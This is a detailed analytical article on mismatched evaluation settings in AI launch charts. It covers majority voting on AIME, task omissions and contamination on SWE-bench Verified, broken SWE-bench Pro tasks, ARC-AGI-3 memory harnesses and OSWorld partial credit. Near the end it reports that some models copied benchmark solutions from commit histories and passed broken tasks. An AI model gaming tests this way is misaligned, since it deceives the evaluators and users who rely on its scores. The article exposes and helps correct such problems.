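OpenAI had used the same design twice. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, the caption explains that solid bars are pass@1 and that the shaded region is a majority vote over 64 samples. An appendix has both scores for each of the three models on AIME 2024:

| Model | pass@1 | consensus@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
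| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Like xAI, OpenAI gave its new model the extra votes here, but it also gave them to the older model. Readers can compare the solid bars with each other or the shaded regions with each other, and o1 scores higher in both comparisons. All three models were also OpenAI's own.

The chart in the o3-mini announcement compared models under different evaluation settings. OpenAI (2025) coloured its older models gray and the new ones yellow, and explained in the text that "the gray shaded regions" were the majority vote with 64 samples. The new model was therefore scored on one attempt and the older ones on up to 64. OpenAI's description of the chart lists o3-mini-high at 83.6%, just above the 83.3% that o1 had reached with voting in September.

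Data Phoenix argued that this makes Babuschkin's defence inaccurate, because OpenAI was showing that o3-mini-high could beat an older model even when the older model had the advantage of voting. Removing o1's votes to match the settings in OpenAI's chart would widen o3-mini-high's lead and strengthen OpenAI's claim, whereas removing Grok 3's votes from xAI's chart turns a 6.7-point lead into a 9.3-point deficit. An unmatched comparison can still support a claim if the mismatch works against the model being promoted, but xAI's mismatch favoured Grok 3.

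Babuschkin was therefore right about the design of the bars but wrong that the comparison was the same. The companies also had different incentives. OpenAI earns money whether a customer picks o1 or o3-mini, so an inflated bar for o1 costs it little. xAI, however, was trying to win customers from a rival.

OpenAI's preview of o3 in December 2024 would have been a better precedent for him. OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous record for any developer's model was 2%. Mark Chen of OpenAI said during the presentation that o3 had reached its score in "aggressive test-time settings". In *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article in his newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert noted that o3's programming rating of 2727 also relied on a consensus vote, with an undisclosed number of samples. He added that people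 commonly missed what the shading in OpenAI's charts meant. xAI thus adopted a design that was already known to confuse readers and that OpenAI hadn't always used carefully.

### Why equal attempts can cost different amounts

If xAI had also scored o3-mini-high by a vote over 64 attempts, the number of attempts would have matched, but the amount of computation might not have. That also depends on how many tokens a model writes per attempt and how much computation each token needs, and both can differ greatly between models.

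For a single model, computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. When the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark raised o3's samples per task from 6 to 1,024, about 171 times as many, the model used about 172 times as much computation. Each attempt used about 55,000 tokens, by Lambert's estimate. A model that needs 5,000 tokens per attempt could make 11 attempts with that many tokens.

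The costs that *MathArena* recorded give some idea of the differences between the models in this dispute. The last column is simply 64 times the cost of one run:

| Model and effort level | AIME 2025, pass@1 | Cost of one run | Cost of 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini (high) | 81.7% | $0.32 | about $20 |
| o3-mini (low) | 48.3% | $0.34 | about $22 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 76.7% | $0.92 | about $59 |
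| o3-mini (high) | 86.7% | $1.92 | about $123 |
| o1 (medium) | 81.7% | $24.06 | about $1,540 |

Sixty-four runs of Grok 3 Mini cost less than one run of o1, and about as much as eleven runs of o3-mini-high. These comparisons are rough, because prices include a profit margin and the cost figures are averages over two competitions for the OpenAI models and four for Grok 3 Mini. But they are enough to show that the budget needed for 64 attempts depends on the model.

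The computation used in a single attempt can also vary. Moving o3-mini from low to high effort raised its score by 38 points and its cost more than fivefold, and both scores are pass@1. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator, raised this objection to OpenAI during the dispute. He thought that Grok looked good in the chart and that the computation behind o3-mini-high's supposedly single attempt "deserves more scrutiny". His objection is a good reason not to assume that pass@1 is the fair measure, but it doesn't justify xAI's chart, which showed Grok 3 Mini's score with 64 attempts beside o3-mini-high's score with one. By these prices, even the cheap Grok 3 Mini cost more than ten times as much as o3-mini-high in that comparison.

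Nobody outside xAI could do this calculation for the full Grok 3. In Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, written the day after the livestream, Lambert asked what the shaded regions represented and noted that the inference cost (the cost of running the model) was unknown for every model in the reasoning charts. xAI's post the next day identified the voting method but gave no token counts or costs. The full Grok 3 wasn't yet available to developers, so there was no price per token to use in estimating its cost.

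### How would o3-mini-high have done with 64 votes?

OpenAI's launch post for o3-mini contains no consensus@64 score for the model on any AIME exam, and neither do *MathArena*'s results. When OpenAI (2025) announced the successor models o3 and o4-mini in April, it reported that both scored 100% on AIME 2025 with a vote among eight answers. Those models could run Python code during the test, and OpenAI said this made their scores unsuitable for comparison with those of models that couldn't. The April post also includes no voting score for o3-mini-high. The score that would complete xAI's chart may exist, but it isn't in any of the places where a reader would expect to find it.

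The results for individual questions allow a rough guess at o3-mini-high's score with voting. *Control-R* reports that on AIME I, the model was right in all four runs on ten questions, in three runs on two questions, in two runs on one question, and never on the other two. Voting would almost certainly get the two questions it answered correctly three times out of four, and probably the one it answered correctly half the time, unless the wrong answers to that question were nearly all the same. That would give a score of about 13 out of 15. On AIME II, the model failed in only about 4 of 60 attempts, so voting would probably get 14 or 15 questions right.

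o3-mini-high's estimated total is 27 or 28 of 30 (90% to 93.3%). If xAI's figures cover both papers, Grok 3 got 28, so a matched vote would most likely have ended in a tie or a one-question lead for Grok 3. A one-question lead would mean very little on a 30-question exam. The estimate could also easily be off by a question or two, because it is based on only four runs per question.

Voting would have helped Grok 3 more than o3-mini-high because Grok 3 answered inconsistently on questions where its most frequent answer was right, and 64 votes removed most of that inconsistency. The gain reflects a real property of the model and would matter to customers who could buy voting as part of the product. But xAI's February 2025 announcement offered users the Think button without a 64-way vote. Grok 4 Heavy, which ran several attempts in parallel, came out in July.

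## How much did leaving out tasks change SWE-bench Verified scores?

Leaving out tasks probably changed the main SWE-bench Verified scores by less than one percentage point, but GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 was only 0.4 points. OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published on 7 August, and called it a new state of the art. Anthropic had reported 74.5% two days earlier in *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025). OpenAI's score covered 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and Anthropic's covered all 500, so it isn't clear which model would have led on the same tasks.

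### Why developers dropped tasks

Each task comes with tests from the real software project. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed, while others pass from the start and must keep passing, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). To run them, the tester must rebuild the project as it stood before the fix, including the libraries it needed. This can be difficult because many of the issues are old. Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) reports that half date from 2020 or earlier and some are twelve years old. An error in the rebuilt environment can make a correct solution fail.

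A tester can find such tasks by running the original human fix. If that fails, the task can't measure the model's ability. In *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), OpenAI said it left out 23 tasks because their solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, gives two typical causes of such failures on its *SWE-bench Verified* benchmark page. Some tests need network access, and some project versions are incompatible with the dependencies the task specifies.

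Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks itself and calls the practice fairly common. Testers ended up with different subsets:

| Tester | Model | Tasks used | Tasks omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 477 | 23 |
| Epoch AI | all models | 484 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 family | 500 | 0 |

Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race* similarly attributes Anthropic's 11 omissions to incompatibility with the company's infrastructure. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic fixed the problems for later models and ran all 500 tasks. So the omitted tasks could be made to work, though that may not have been easy.

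There is no sign that OpenAI picked the 23 omitted tasks to help GPT-5. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* had listed the same 23 four months earlier. OpenAI also disclosed the omission on both GPT-5 launch pages. The main page mentions a fixed subset of 477 tasks, and the developer page names the missing ones.

Anthropic also explained, in a methodology note at the end of the Opus 4.1 announcement, that Claude 4 scores cover the full 500 problems and OpenAI's scores cover a subset of 477. GPT-5 wasn't out yet, so the note applied to older OpenAI models such as o3.

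### What a score on 477 tasks implies for all 500

The omitted tasks can move a score only so far. Suppose a model scores s on n tasks. It has solved s·n of them, and 500 − n tasks are missing. If it would have failed every missing task, its score on the full benchmark is

s·n/500.

If it would have solved every missing task, its score is

(s·n + 500 − n)/500.

GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks would be between 71.5% and 76.1%. OpenAI reported 74.9% on 477 tasks, which is about 357.3 tasks solved. (OpenAI probably averaged several runs, because neither 357 nor 358 solved tasks would round to 74.9%.) The lower bound assumes that GPT-5 would fail all 23 missing tasks, and the upper bound assumes that it would solve them all.

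| Model | Reported score | Tasks | Lowest possible on 500 | Highest possible on 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 477 | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 477 | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 500 | 74.5% | 74.5% |

The bounds show that Claude Opus 4.1 would beat o3 by 4 points even if o3 had solved all 23 missing tasks. They don't settle the comparison with GPT-5, whose score could be anywhere from 3 points below Opus 4.1's to 1.6 points above it.

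OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.1's score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if the omitted tasks are "conservatively scored as 0". Neither GPT-5 page gives the equivalent figure, 71.5%, although readers can calculate it from the number of tasks. Publishing it would have made the problem obvious, because it is below the score Anthropic had announced that week.

The lower bound isn't a fairer score than the reported one, though. It counts a task as the model's failure even when the tester's machine caused the failure. The real effect depends on how the model would have done on the missing tasks in a working environment. If it would have solved a share q of them, its score changes by

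((500 − n)/500) × (q − s).

The 23 missing tasks are 4.6% of the benchmark. If GPT-5's success rate on them were 10 points lower than on the others, its score would fall by about half a point. A large change would require a very different success rate on the missing tasks.

### Were the missing tasks harder?

The 23 tasks don't look like a random sample. According to Brand and Denain, nearly half of the benchmark comes from Django, a framework for building websites, so a random 23 should include about ten or eleven Django tasks. OpenAI's list has two, along with seven from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, presumably because some projects are harder to rebuild than others. Statistical methods for random subsets therefore don't apply, but the mix of projects doesn't show whether the missing tasks are harder for a model.

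The best evidence on the difficulty of the excluded tasks comes from Epoch AI, which left out 16 of the 500. It checked the effect using results from the benchmark's maintainers, who had run every task. GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% on the full set and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks. It must therefore have solved about 10 of the 16, or 63%, slightly above its rate on the other tasks.

In the worst case, a model that solved every other task but none of the 16 would lose 3.2 points. Epoch AI expects the effect to be far smaller, because at least one run in the maintainers' results solved 11 of the 16.

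This is good evidence that the effect is small, but it is weaker for the strongest models. No run in that set of results solved the other five tasks, perhaps because they were very hard or still broken. If no model can solve them, a model that solves 60% of the remaining benchmark could still do equally well on the 16, so excluding them might not change its score. But a model that solves 90% of the remaining benchmark could solve at most 69% of the 16, so excluding them would raise its score by about 0.7 points or more.

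OpenAI's 23 tasks aren't the same set as Epoch AI's 16, and OpenAI's launch pages don't include a similar check. But Epoch AI's numbers suggest some plausible cases:

| Missing tasks GPT-5 would solve | GPT-5 on all 500 | Compared with Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 23 | 71.5% | 3.0 points behind |
| 14 of 23, roughly GPT-5 mini's rate on Epoch AI's 16 | 74.3% | 0.2 behind |
| 16 of 23, roughly the share of Epoch AI's 16 that any run solved | 74.7% | 0.2 ahead |
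| 17 of 23, roughly GPT-5's rate on the other 477 | 74.9% | 0.4 ahead |
| 23 of 23 | 76.1% | 1.6 ahead |

GPT-5 needs to solve 16 of the 23 omitted tasks to stay ahead. The three middle rows all seem reasonable and differ by only about half a point, but the two models change order between them. The omissions may have barely affected GPT-5's score and still decided which company could claim the record.

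Checking this required knowing which tasks were missing. OpenAI had published their names, so Anthropic could have used its own task-by-task results. Opus 4.1 solved about 372.5 of 500 tasks. Depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it solved, its score on OpenAI's 477-task subset is between 73.3% and 78.1%. If it solved fewer than 15 of the 23, it beat GPT-5 on that subset.

### A lead of two tasks

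A lead of 0.4 points equals two tasks out of 500. The gap between two separately tested models with scores near 75% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, using the formula in the first section. If the models tend to fail the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 2 points. GPT-5's lead was at most a fifth of that, so the two scores would have been statistically tied even if no tasks had been left out.

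The omissions matter even though the gap is too small to read anything into, because OpenAI relied on that gap when it claimed the state of the art. Chance is as likely to help one model as the other, so its effect tends to cancel out over many launches. But if the omitted tasks are harder than the rest, leaving them out helps the developer every time.

The omissions are mostly harmless in comparisons among OpenAI's own models. GPT-5 scored 74.9% and o3 scored 69.1% on the same 477 tasks, so differences in the task set can't explain the 5.8-point gap.

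### Settings that moved the scores further

Leaving out tasks had a small effect compared with other settings, as GPT-5 mini's scores show. OpenAI reported 71.0% for the model on 477 tasks, 11 points more than the 59.9% on the maintainers' leaderboard. Even if GPT-5 mini had failed all 23 missing tasks, OpenAI's figure would only drop to 67.7%, so at least 7.8 of the 11 points must have another cause.

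Much of the gap between OpenAI's score and the SWE-bench maintainers' score probably comes from the harness, the software that runs the model on the tasks. To compare language models, the maintainers run every model with the same simple agent, which gives it a command line and no special tools. OpenAI used its own setup and ran the model at high effort. The maintainers also warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of their agent aren't necessarily comparable, because version 2 changed how models issue commands.

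Brand and Denain collected larger differences. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-Agent harness and 33.2% with the Agentless harness. A version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. In Brand and Denain's runs, some models often failed tasks because they couldn't call the tools correctly. Developers tune their models for particular harnesses, so a uniform harness can put some models at a disadvantage.

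In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet launch, the selection rule also made a larger difference than the omitted tasks. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* claimed state-of-the-art performance in a chart caption and put the harness details in an appendix. According to *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of notes on the models, Anthropic reported 63.7% on the 489 tasks in the ordinary setup and 70.3% when it generated solutions in parallel and ranked them.

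*Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* describes the method on two other benchmarks, AIME and the science test GPQA. Claude wrote 256 responses to each question, and a learned scoring model picked the best. Anthropic used a similar approach for SWE-bench Verified. Unlike pass@k, this approach doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a customer with enough computing power could do the same. But it still differs from a single attempt, and it raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 6.6 points. Leaving out 11 tasks could have changed the ordinary score by at most 1.4 points, since 63.7% on 489 tasks would be between 62.3% and 64.5% on all 500.

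That lower bound may explain a discrepancy between sources. Brand and Denain describe the same improvement as a rise from 62.3% to 70.2%, almost 8 points. Counting the 11 missing tasks as failures lowers 63.7% to exactly 62.3%. If their starting figure came from this calculation, the comparison counts the missing tasks as failures in the ordinary score but not in the higher one, and overstates the benefit of the selection step by more than a point.

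Even on the same tasks, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 would have been tested under different settings. OpenAI ran GPT-5 at high effort, with a short prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI disclosed both settings and said the prompt had not helped o3. Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 with a command line and a file editor, and without extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. Any of these differences could have changed a score by more than 0.4 points.

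### Corrections that apply to every model

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified itself by leaving out many more tasks. In 2024, it hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers for each task. It removed a task if any reviewer found a serious problem, such as a vague description or a test that would reject valid solutions. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o's best score with a public harness rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

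A 17-point increase is several times larger than any that 23 missing tasks could produce. But it didn't give OpenAI the same kind of advantage over its rivals, because the new benchmark had its own name and everybody could run the same 500 tasks. The reviewers also judged tasks by their descriptions and tests, not by whether a particular model had solved them. OpenAI then confirmed that scores had risen within individual difficulty levels, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks. Removing only the hard ones would have left those scores unchanged.

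Epoch AI reports that the maintainers have since fixed many of the environment problems for the official leaderboard, though some may remain. Such a repair can raise the score of any model that can solve the repaired task, whereas an exclusion by one developer affects only the scores that developer measures.

When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores improved significantly. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and removed the older results from its default chart. A developer that compared its own model's new score with a rival's score from before the upgrade would show a misleading lead, even though both scores came from Epoch AI.

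### Why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

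OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%). It didn't audit the other 362, which may also include flawed tasks. The 59.4% rate can't be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model had trouble with.

Most of the flaws made the tests too strict. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task from the Python code checker Pylint required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.

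Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was invalid. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve and judged 14 invalid, a lower rate than OpenAI's. OpenAI used more reviewers and looked at more tasks, but the estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. By either estimate, the benchmark has more bad tasks than OpenAI left out of its scores.

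The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. The model's chain of thought included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in a later version. The 31 tasks add 6.2 points to a score, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months, though GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without relying on memorized information.

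OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples show that contamination affected all three developers' models, but not how many points each model gained from it, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores in a launch chart.

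Because OpenAI competed on the benchmark it was judging, readers could reasonably want outside confirmation. Epoch AI now also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, as the replacement, but later in 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five for each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who had independently audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24%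 of the tasks were unsolvable.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but the human reviewers counted only 482 sound ones, so by their count the top model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. In others, the model may have already known the answer or found it during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes). To prevent this when it runs SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes the part of the history that follows each issue.

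## Which settings are disputed in the launches of 2025 and 2026?

Recent disputes are mostly about the tools a model may use during a test, the number of agents working on each question and the harness that manages the model's memory. The prompt matters less than it did in the Gemini comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with the harness that the benchmark's organisers use to compare models from different companies.

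### Grok 4: tools and extra agents

xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, five months after the disputed Grok 3 chart. It reported three scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many subjects:

| Setting | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | 25.4% | |
| Grok 4 with tools | 38.6% | 13.2 points |
| Grok 4 Heavy, several agents | 44.4% | 5.8 points |

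A model with tools can search for facts and run calculations instead of relying on memory. Grok 4 Heavy also has several agents work on the same question before it gives one answer. xAI listed these scores beside those of rival companies' single models. The 25.4% should be compared with the score of a rival tested without tools, and the 38.6% with that of a single rival model with tools. The 44.4% is directly comparable only to the score of another multi-agent system.

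Tools account for about 70% of the 19-point rise. If the rivals gained about as much from tools as Grok 4 did, comparing all the models with tools would remove most of the mismatch, even if the number of agents still differed. xAI also had a better defence than it had for Grok 3's 64 votes, because customers could buy Grok 4 Heavy.

Developers now often state in the row label whether models used tools. OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, labels its Humanity's Last Exam row "w/ tools". Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. The label doesn't specify which tools each model had.

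### What the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses do

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, in March 2026. The model gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by making moves. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with the median for people who completed the level. Games can run to hundreds of moves, so what the model retains from one move to the next matters a great deal.

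ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's model. The model chooses which notes to carry forward and loses the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had reported that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, kept a record of past moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

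The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. For Astra, that meant two settings:

1. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, in a form that outsiders can't read.
2. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, where the Standard harness would cut off its beginning.

Suppose a model works out on move 40 that a switch opens a door only while a guard is facing left. With the Standard harness, the model has to write that down or work it out again on move 41, whereas with the Provider Adapter it still has its earlier reasoning.

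Astra took unusually good notes. ARC Prize found that it had invented a compact shorthand to record positions, rules and planned moves. Even so, notes were a poor substitute for retained reasoning, as the scores and costs at each effort level show:

| Effort level | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
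| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Changing the harness raised the score by 36 to 80 points, depending on the effort level. With the Provider Adapter, scores varied by only about 3 points across effort levels.

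Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and, on the games it solved with both harnesses, also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. Critics therefore can't object that the higher scores took extra computation, as they could with Grok 3, whose higher score in xAI's chart required 64 times as many attempts.

Small differences in the table don't mean much because each score comes from a single run. This may be why Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every run in the table cost more than that, and the policy contains no explanation for the exception.

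### What OpenAI claimed, and who led

OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that it left almost no room for a higher score. OpenAI's table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two lower scores came from the Standard harness. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The footnote didn't include Astra's score on the Standard harness, which was 62.7%.

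In *GPT-6 Astra*, a Hacker News thread posted by kibae on launch day, a commenter called the scorecard "extremely misleading". The commenter quoted a note from OpenAI's page estimating that Sol would score around 30% with the same harness as Astra. The note isn't in the surviving copy of the page, which OpenAI edited several times after publication. With that estimate, the comparisons look like this:

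| Setting | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI's memory settings | 99.9% | about 30% (estimate) | not applicable |
| *Launch table (unmatched)* | *99.9%* | *7.8%* | *30.2%* |

Astra led Opus 5 by 32.5 points under matched settings and by 69.7 points in the launch table. This is a milder case than Gemini Ultra on 5-shot MMLU or Grok 3 on AIME, because Astra still led when the settings matched.

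It is much less clear how Opus 5 would do with a harness that suited it. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. This suggests that scores near 100% are weak evidence of which model is better, because a good enough harness may bring several models to that level. It doesn't show that Opus 5 would match Astra in a Provider Adapter run, because it is a vendor's result and ARC Prize's rules for its official tests are stricter.

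### Which score ARC Prize treats as comparable

ARC Prize recommends the Standard score for comparing companies, because the shared interface provides a "consistent, apples-to-apples comparison across providers". It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. The Provider Adapter score instead measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

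The original rules for ARC-AGI-3 were stricter. At its launch, The Decoder reported that the official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses because the organisers wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system for the task. The exclusion followed tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

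OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no knowledge of the games. OpenAI pointed out in July that it used both in its own products, and reported that they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while cutting its output tokens to about a sixth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said that harnesses made for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings available to all API users were acceptable. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, and wanted them to report the settings and the cost clearly.

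That article introduced another mismatch by ranking Sol's 38.3% above Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score is for the public games, while Opus 5's is for the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize uses for its official leaderboard. OpenAI's July post doesn't mention Opus 5. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the Semi-Private set, but with the official harness Sol scored 7.8% there and 13.3% on the public games, so it isn't clear how to adjust for the difference. If Sol would score about 30% on the Semi-Private set, as in the note quoted on Hacker News, the two models were roughly tied.

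ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, a third harness that let the model write and run code. Astra built tools for individual games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no code interpreter.

### How the press reported the gap

ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. Buntz (2026) led with the Standard score in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison led with the 99.9% but also gave the 62.7% and both costs.

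Other outlets repeated OpenAI's comparison, including the technology site TNW. TNW (2026) later admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch article had compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The correction gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison and calls that an enormous jump.

The correction's headline is overstated, though. If Sol would score about 30% with OpenAI's memory settings, those settings alone can't account for most of Astra's 99.9%.

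Reporters also disagreed about who could use the Provider Adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* called it proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW pointed out that it relies on documented features that any developer can call. TNW's description is more useful because, although Anthropic can't run Claude on OpenAI's system, anyone building a product with Astra can turn on the same settings, and OpenAI recommends that they do.

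The gap drew extra attention because of how OpenAI presented the launch. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) took its headline from the company's slogan, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the moment AGI was created. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it wasn't claiming the model was AGI. It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. This caution applies to both the 99.9% and the 62.7%.

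### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

Scores can also differ because testers mark unfinished work differently. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer. The best score in the benchmark's paper is 20.6%. OpenAI counted partial credit, while the paper's figure includes only tasks the model completed in full.

In an invented example, a model must file an expense claim by copying five amounts from receipts into a spreadsheet, adding them up, saving the sheet as a PDF and emailing it to the accounts department. The grader makes eight equally weighted checks, one for each amount and one each for the total, the PDF and the email. The model copies one amount incorrectly, so the total is wrong too, but it does everything else correctly.

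The model scores 6 out of 8, or 75%, with partial credit, and zero if only finished tasks count. The second rule is closer to how the accounts department would judge the claim, but the first distinguishes this model from one that never started the task.

The two scoring rules could produce OpenAI's figure and the paper's figure from the same results. For example, a model that finished 20.6% of tasks and earned an average of 65.5% of the credit on the rest would have a partial score of 72.6%. Astra's full-completion rate can't be calculated from its partial score and could be anything up to 72.6%, so this example doesn't show that Astra finished only a fifth of its tasks.

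Scoring rules can also change how models rank. If one model does 80% of the work on every task but finishes none, and another finishes 60% of tasks and makes no progress on the rest, the first ranks higher when partial work earns credit, and the second ranks higher when only finished tasks count.

The task set also differs. OpenAI used only tasks that work without internet access, and its post doesn't show whether these are easier than the others. The row label in OpenAI's table identifies both the subset and the partial scoring, but the main text gives 72.6% "on OSWorld 2.0", with a footnote about the subset.

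Within OpenAI's table, the comparison with Anthropic looks sound. Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same subset, also with partial credit, in results reproduced by the benchmark team. OpenAI used the official settings for Claude instead of the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's own report on Fable 5.1. Astra's 2.4-point lead doesn't come from partial credit, but partial credit may account for most of the gap between its 72.6% and the paper's 20.6%.

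### Smaller differences in OpenAI's table

The footnotes to the Astra launch post describe several other settings that differed between models:

| Benchmark | What differed | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode Main (programming) | Astra got an extra message asking for clean code that follows the project's conventions | Astra 53.3%, Fable 5 53.5% |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | Astra and Sol had no six-hour limit; the "Fable" scores came from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards | Astra 42.4%, Fable 5.1 30.4% |
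| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | Opus 5 answered when the provider refused Fable 5.1's requests | Astra 63.4%, Fable 5.1 58.1% |

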